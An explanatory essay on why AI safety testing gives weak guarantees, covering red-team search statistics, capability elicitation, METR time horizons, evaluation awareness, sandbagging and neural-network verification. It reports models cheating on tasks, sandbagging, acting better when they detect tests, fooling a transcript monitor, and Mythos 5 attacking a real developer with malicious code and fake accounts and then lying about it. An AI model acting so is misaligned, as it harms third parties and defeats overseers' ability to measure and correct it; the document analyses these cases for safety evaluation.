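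Hours can be converted into a detection probability by assuming that every hour has the same chance of success. If the average time to a find is T, a search of h hours succeeds with probability s = 1 − e^(−h/T). With T at seven hours, a seven-hour search would succeed 63 per cent of the time and a 21-hour search 95 per cent. For an unbroken system, T is unknown, but a clean search of 60 hours makes any T below 20 hours unlikely. The firm could then tell its board that an attacker as good as its red team would probably need at least 20 hours on average. That is more useful than a report that the assistant passed, although it offers little assurance against a patient attacker who has 200 hours. The constant chance is also a simplification, because red teams try their best ideas first and the last ten hours are usually less productive than the first ten.

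### From a failed test to a missing ability

Red teams look for bad behaviour, and they can recognise a leak when it happens. Tests for dangerous abilities are less direct, because a developer can't have a model attack a real power grid to find out whether it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause serious harm, design proxy tasks (harmless or smaller versions of the dangerous ones), and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the developer infers that it lacks the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this inference depends on at least three assumptions, which developers rarely state.

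The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. For misuse by people, this means finding every route an attacker could find. That may be possible with enough expert help, but it is much harder if the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be substantially harder to justify assuming that evaluators have found every route for a model acting on its own, since the model might find routes that no human has.

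The proxy task must also be necessary for the dangerous one. Suppose a developer tests a model on laboratory troubleshooting as a proxy for helping to make a biological weapon, and the model fails. The developer can conclude that the model couldn't help make the weapon only if nobody could help without being able to pass that test. A model that was hopeless at troubleshooting might still supply the missing part of a plan to someone who already had the laboratory skills. Developers often choose proxies to find out whether a model that passes is dangerous. A test too easy to show that can still be useful for ruling out danger, because failing an easy test is strong evidence of inability, whereas a model could fail a very hard test and still be capable of harm.

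Finally, the evaluators must have got the model to perform as well as it can. Results from 2025 show how much this can matter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in the company's own test on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's test, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Google DeepMind raised its reported score on its only test of AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts instead of one. Here too, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the assumption for misuse, but not for a model acting on its own, which might also be underperforming on purpose.

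The search misses the dangerous ability if any one of these assumptions fails, so s depends on all of them. A developer that is 80 per cent sure of each, and has no reason to think they fail together, should put s at about 51 per cent. If the prior chance of the dangerous ability was 10 per cent and the system then failed the tests, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

To forecast the next model's dangerous abilities, developers look for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear first, and plan to stop or add safeguards when they see one. The plan works only if the precursor appears long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to test the model in between. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can show this rigorously, since both abilities may depend on something else and arrive together.

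They want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and to halt high-risk development when the defence is inadequate. They acknowledge that nobody could yet defend the assumption of full elicitation for a model acting on its own. Their rule would therefore stop any high-risk project that relies on evaluations to argue against that danger, so a developer who thinks the danger is remote will find the rule far too strict. Requiring developers only to state their assumptions is much easier to accept, and would at least let readers see which assumptions a given finding of "no dangerous capability" depends on.

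### Measuring abilities near the top of the scale

Developers now often need to show that a new model can't carry out AI research without people, because a model with that ability might speed up AI progress so much that no one could add safeguards in time. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is relevant to this claim. METR gives models software tasks for which it has human completion times, then estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Ruling out an ability requires the upper end of that estimate, which has become very uncertain.

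A test can't measure the limit of a model's ability if the model passes nearly all of it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model passed so much of the test that the estimate depended on the few remaining long tasks, and METR had often guessed the human times for those.

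METR (2026) had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
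|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks where it needed data most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

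METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well have been right, but arguing from the trend assumes that this model hadn't jumped ahead of it, which is what a capability test is supposed to check.

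METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model behaving badly in fairly obvious ways, which suggested that it would catch worse behaviour too. In effect, the misconduct served as a set of planted faults. METR added that it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A lower count of finds could mean either that there is less to find or that s has fallen.

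Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the data support claims about the pace of progress better than claims about what a particular model can't do.

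METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

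The open-ended tasks gave different results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR has since rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The samples are small because an expert has to grade each answer, whereas a program can grade thousands of coding attempts overnight.

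Results from ordinary work also suggest that the checkable tasks overstate what models can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

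To show that a model can't do something, it is safer to use a proxy task that is easier for models than the real one. If the coding tasks are easier for models than real research, a model that fails them will almost certainly fail at research too. However, current models pass most of the coding tasks, so a developer that wants to show that its model can't do research now has to rely on the judgement tasks, where the samples are small and the search is often short. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had 10 business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks.

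### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

A developer can also search records of what its models have already done. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to an outside organisation's systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

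That review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, all those in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security exercise. Anthropic used AI agents to search them because there were so many. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and the missed set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

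The probability that such a search detects an incident is the product of three chances: that the transcript is in the pile, that the first scan flags it, and that the reviewer recognises it. The July search missed the January incident because the transcript wasn't in the pile. Widening the pile from 141,000 to 481 million was therefore the right correction, and it makes another gap of that kind much less likely.

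The four known incidents can serve as planted faults for estimating the other two chances. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search with an s of only 47 per cent would do so one time in 20. Such a search would miss all of five further incidents only about 4 per cent of the time, but it would miss a single further incident more often than not. Even 47 per cent may be too high a lower limit. Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it set up the wider search, and all four came from security exercises that the same outside partner had built, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find an incident of another type.

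A test by Anthropic also showed directly that an AI reviewer can miss such things. The company checked whether one of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts after the event, would have caught the incident it considers most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge the actions harmless. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. The reviewer used in the search of 481 million transcripts did catch this incident, but it might have missed a less obvious one with equally persuasive reasoning. METR has begun an independent investigation with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The cases it finds could be compared with Anthropic's in the same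 way as those of the two red teams.

So the transcripts Anthropic searched probably contain few or no other break-ins of this severity that left visible signs of internet access. This doesn't show that the models have a low failure rate. Dividing three by 481 million would give an upper bound of about six in a billion, but that figure would be meaningless because there were very few transcripts in which a model had both an open connection and a reason to attack something.

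When Anthropic recreated such conditions in a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe because, in Barnett and Thiergart's terms, the list of threats was incomplete. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

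Anthropic cautions against reading the 82 per cent as a rate for ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks create the same conditions. In every run where a model did serious harm, it had also written, correctly, that some part of the simulated situation was fake.

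## Systems that behave differently when tested

The methods described so far depend on the office assistant treating a tester's request as it would an employee's. Current models can often tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The clues may include a company that doesn't exist, a tempting file left in plain view or a mail server that responds oddly. If the assistant is more careful when it notices such clues, the test shows how it behaves under observation, and the firm learns much less about how it behaves the rest of the time.

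### Why more tests do not help

Suppose the assistant leaks on 1 per cent of real requests, recognises 99 per cent of tests and never leaks in a test it recognises. If it leaks in 1 per cent of the tests it does not recognise, it leaks in one test in 10,000 overall. A supplier that ran 10,000 tests would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no leak, and would then report an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 when the true rate is 100 in 10,000. A million tests would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be about one in 10,000. Larger samples reduce random error, but this error arises because the assistant behaves differently in tests and in use.

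Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests and behaves well in those tests as a result. If it fails at rate p in use, it fails at rate p(1 − a) in tests, so n tests without a failure support an upper bound of 3/(n(1 − a)) on the failure rate in use.

| Share of tests recognised (a) | Failure rate in tests, if 1% in use | Chance of a clean run of 10,000 tests | Corrected bound after a clean run |
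|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 3 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | practically zero | 6 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 30 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 300 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 3,000 in 10,000 |

If the model recognises half of its tests, the supplier can double the bound. As the share it recognises, a, approaches 100 per cent, the bound becomes useless and small errors in measuring a have large effects. Raising a from 99 to 99.9 per cent, for example, increases the bound tenfold. The correction also assumes that the model recognises all kinds of test equally often. The requests most likely to provoke a leak may also look the most like tests, in which case even the corrected bound is too low.

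### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that most of the models overestimated their accuracy, and that the researchers wanted future testing to include evaluation awareness as a separate measure.

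A model that can correctly say, when asked, whether it is being tested may never raise the question while working. Researchers therefore also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research recalled first seeing unprompted remarks about being tested from Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases. OpenAI's o3 later showed significantly stronger signs. Questioning a model and reading its reasoning can give very different figures. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2 per cent of runs, but identified this purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards what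 the exercise was for.

Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't write down. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far the signals connect a belief about being tested to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored high for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. If the model behaved naturally in the other 57 per cent, an a of 43 per cent would raise a bound by a factor of only 1.75. But the judge may miss some awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cheema also points out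 that the system card, in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests, gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Other developers' models show the same trend. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' measured awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within months. In early December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). It now also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

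### What recognition does to behaviour

A model could recognise every test without changing its behaviour, so researchers also have to measure whether recognition has an effect. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it did. They trained o3 to reason about a written policy against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user, fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the fall. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) count this as one of two cases,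 the other involving Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that a current model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a set of such traps, but it did exploit flaws that an ordinary coding benchmark happened to contain. peralice calls the findings tentative because the work took a couple of days and the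 line was tried on only one task.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the middle of long tasks worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

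A model that has learned to do well in tests is likely to work around a warning if it treats the exercise as a test of skill, but to heed the warning if it treats the exercise as a test of caution. This may also explain why a single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose. A supplier therefore can't tell just from counting how often its assistant mentions tests whether the measured failure rate is too low or too high.

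### Sandbagging

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes between a model presenting itself as safer or more cooperative than it is and a model underperforming on a test of ability, which is called sandbagging. If a model sandbags a virology test, its developer might conclude from the low score that it needs no special safeguards, even though it could have answered most of the questions. Awareness of being tested can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A score raised this way overstates the model's ability, so it is less dangerous than a sandbagged score to someone trying to show that an ability is absent.

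Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and their collaborators used an auditing game to test ways of detecting sandbagging (Taylor, Black et al., *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A blue team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that looked only at the models' answers failed because the red team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones convincingly, including a plausible pattern of mistakes. Methods that examined internal signals were more promising but not dependable.

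Further training worked much better at recovering the hidden abilities. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This hardly matters to a developer that wants an upper bound on ability, because it can use the score after training in either case. The method does need correct demonstrations, as it did with the password-locked models. The red team had also trained its models to sandbag, and a model that had come to sandbag without being deliberately trained to might respond differently to further training.

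### The Mythos 5 test

In July 2026 UK AISI gave several models an exercise in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

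XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, the model guessed that the target network downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to a project there, owned by a real developer with no connection to the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. When an outside programmer spotted the malicious part, the model called it an honest mistake and tried to add it again. The code was never approved, and investigators found no real harm. In its reasoning, the model had treated the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise.

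Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI recreated the moment just before the malicious submission, with another model imitating the internet. On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the full history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the exercise was on the live internet and that the developer was outside its scope. With all 16, Mythos 5 generally said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. An evaluator who relied on the model's answers would have had a much better impression of it.

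The researchers then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common this was among eight models.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason written when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
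| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5's zero is better evidence of restraint. By the rule of three, a score of zero over 300 independent runs would put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the true rate. But the test repeated 100 exercises three times each, so the bound could be as high as 3 per cent if the repeats added no information.

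### Better training or awareness of the test

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues don't deny this, but they say that nobody can confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise the exercises as tests of alignment. The reasons the newer models gave fit either explanation, since a model that had recognised a test of its restraint would probably also write that an attack is out of scope.

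The table allows a rough check on how much awareness could explain. Suppose training had changed nothing, and Mythos 5.1 would still attack in 60 per cent of the runs it didn't recognise as tests and in none of the others. Its overall rate would be 0.3 per cent only if it recognised 99.5 per cent of the runs. For Opus 5 the figure is about 98 per cent. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness visibly shaped a choice in only 35 per cent of Mythos 5.1's transcripts and 32 per cent of Opus 5's. Those audits used different tests, and their scores may have missed some awareness, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But unless the newer models recognised nearly all of UK AISI's exercises, something else about them must have improved too.

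Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test would be more informative than ones that count how often it does. UK AISI could tell Mythos 5 that the exercise measures its restraint. If the model then stopped attacking, awareness alone would be enough to produce the improvement. UK AISI could also give Mythos 5.1 an exercise realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test, or Anthropic could suppress the model's internal signal of being tested. If the model still refused to attack, training would be the better explanation. Anthropic, unlike outsiders, could also compare copies of one model from before and after its alignment training. Training and awareness may both contribute, since training on many artificial dilemmas could teach a model to behave well and to recognise such dilemmas.

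In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it still attacked in 32 per cent. Here the test may instead overstate the danger, because a model that has correctly concluded that nothing is real might behave better when the consequences are real. But Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion about real people, often on poor grounds. When asked whether the developer was real, it frequently cited a file in his project that showed only that he used an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that OpenAI found signs in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic that models thought they were in a simulation. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is simulated.

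### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated research work in which a model has opportunities to sabotage safety research. None of the models tested could reliably tell the transcripts from real ones. UK AISI found no sabotage by three Claude models in these settings, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. A later round again found no unprompted sabotage. In tests of whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI was also concerned about increasing evaluation awareness, since later models may easily recognise a setting that an earlier model could not.

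Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The July exercise used a real internet connection, which helped make it realistic but also let the model reach a real developer. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. Its follow-up exercises were fully simulated and harmed nobody, but GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left that model out of their main analysis of the July incident.

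A developer can replay real conversations instead of inventing situations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. But real conversations seldom contain the situations that worry developers most. Few of the office assistant's past conversations will include an opportunity to leak the merger papers, and if the supplier adds one, the conversation may again look like a test.

Developers can also look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that differs between tests and ordinary conversations, and then dampen that pattern while the model works. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of trying this on Claude Opus 4.6. Dampening one such pattern made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour, to a rate above that of Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Dampening random patterns had much smaller effects. The audit without this step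 had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. Dampening gives a better estimate of the rate of misaligned behaviour but not an upper bound, because the model may also represent being tested in ways that the researchers haven't found.

Monitoring a system in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, and argues that staged release and live monitoring should become the main means of control. A failure in real use can do real harm, so developers start with few users and limited permissions. Monitors may also miss failures. Anthropic's own check suggested that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in a separate incident.

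Live monitoring can also show how far test results differ from results in use. If the assistant leaks on one in 1,000 requests in use but on one in 5,000 in tests, the supplier can multiply its test rate for that kind of leak by five. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and use in this way. However, the supplier needs a fair number of real leaks to calculate the factor, and it can't assume that the same factor applies to a failure that has not yet happened in use.

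## Looking inside a model and proving things about it

Testers mostly judge a model by its outputs, which can mislead them if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. Dijkstra's remedy for ordinary programs was to reason from the program's text. A developer can try this with a neural network through formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated specification. Another option is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Either method could in principle cover requests that nobody has tried.

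### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program given to it, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever disclose a salary. Take any program, A, and write a new one that runs A, discards its output and then prints the salary list. The new program discloses salaries if and only if A finishes. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no program can do this.

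The theorem concerns a single checker for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. Engineers can also write a program in a restricted form that makes a proof possible, or accept a checker that sometimes rejects harmless programs. Many programming languages come with such a checker, which rejects code that might mix up numbers and text.

It doesn't prevent proofs about neural networks either. One pass through a network is a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so it always finishes, and a model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs. But checking them all would take too much computation. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, so there are about 4 × 10^37 possible inputs of just eight pieces.

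Rice's theorem applies again when the AI system is an agent that can write and run programs. If the office assistant can do this, no general method can predict everything its programs might do. The supplier can avoid this problem by running the programs behind a barrier that limits what they can reach, since it can prove things about the barrier without knowing what will run behind it.

### Checking a property of a network

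Much of the research on verifying networks concerns those built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If we fix which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, the network becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly compute its possible outputs. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of these two states, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

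Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that there is probably no shortcut that always works. They started from a classic logic problem called 3-SAT, which consists of a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues wrote true as 1 and false as 0 and built a small piece of network for each clause, which computes

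y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where the q's are the clause's three alternatives. If all three are 0, y is 0. If one or more are 1, y is exactly 1. The network then adds up the y's, so the total can equal the number of clauses only if some choice of values satisfies them all. (Extra ReLUs deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) A fast way to find out what any ReLU network can output would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, along with every other problem in the large class called NP. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves them all quickly, and most experts expect that none exists.

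Proving things about a network has the same imbalance as testing it. Running the network once is enough to confirm that a given input makes it misbehave, but if no such input exists, nobody knows how to guarantee a comparably short proof of that.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues applied their method to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that the networks always output that the way is clear when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest annual contest for verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools in the contest answered all 186 questions about these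 networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

The contest's main track had 3,373 questions, most of them about whether small changes to an input could push the output outside a permitted range. The overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, answered 94 per cent of the questions, though its success varied between benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Answered by the overall winner |
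|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the contest included only 18 questions about it, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, were much harder for their size. They were far smaller than current language models, with only two or three layers, and classified about 60 per cent of images correctly.

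The sentence classifiers are the closest of these to the office assistant. They recognise, for instance, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools checked only the small network that takes that list as input. The tools found 662 of the 1,080 requirements to be false. A verified classifier could still be useful as a filter in front of a larger model, but the proof wouldn't cover the larger model or the step that turns sentences into numbers.

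Verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported verifying all 200 of the vision-transformer properties, while the overall winner verified only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, so a false report of success would probably go unnoticed, and ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goals include requiring tools to produce a proof when they report that no counterexample exists, which a simpler program could then check.

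Researchers have begun to try something similar with small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for certifying that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, will still predict the same next word piece when the numbers that represent its input change very slightly. At the largest disturbance reported, 0.002, the method certified 54 per cent of cases, but attacks showed that two of the certificates were wrong. The researchers widened the safety margin until the attacks found no more errors, which reduced the share of certified cases to 40 per cent. This margin is only as reliable as the attacks used to set it. The certificates don't cover a reworded request, because a disturbance of 0.002 is far too small to turn one word into another.

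### A guarantee for networks of any size

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about large networks because it requires no knowledge of how they work. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier, such as a network that labels pictures. They make many copies of a picture, add random noise to each one and take the label that the network gives most often. They prove that small changes to the picture cannot alter the answer of this "smoothed" classifier.

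Suppose there are only two labels, and the network gives the winning one to a share p of the noisy copies. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every picture within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

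Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give the winning label to a share p of the copies. It divides the pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, this classifier still gives the winning label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, that probability falls from 99 per cent to 63 per cent when d is 1, and reaches 50 per cent when d is 1.16. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the vote can't change while d is below 1.16. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p and σ alone.

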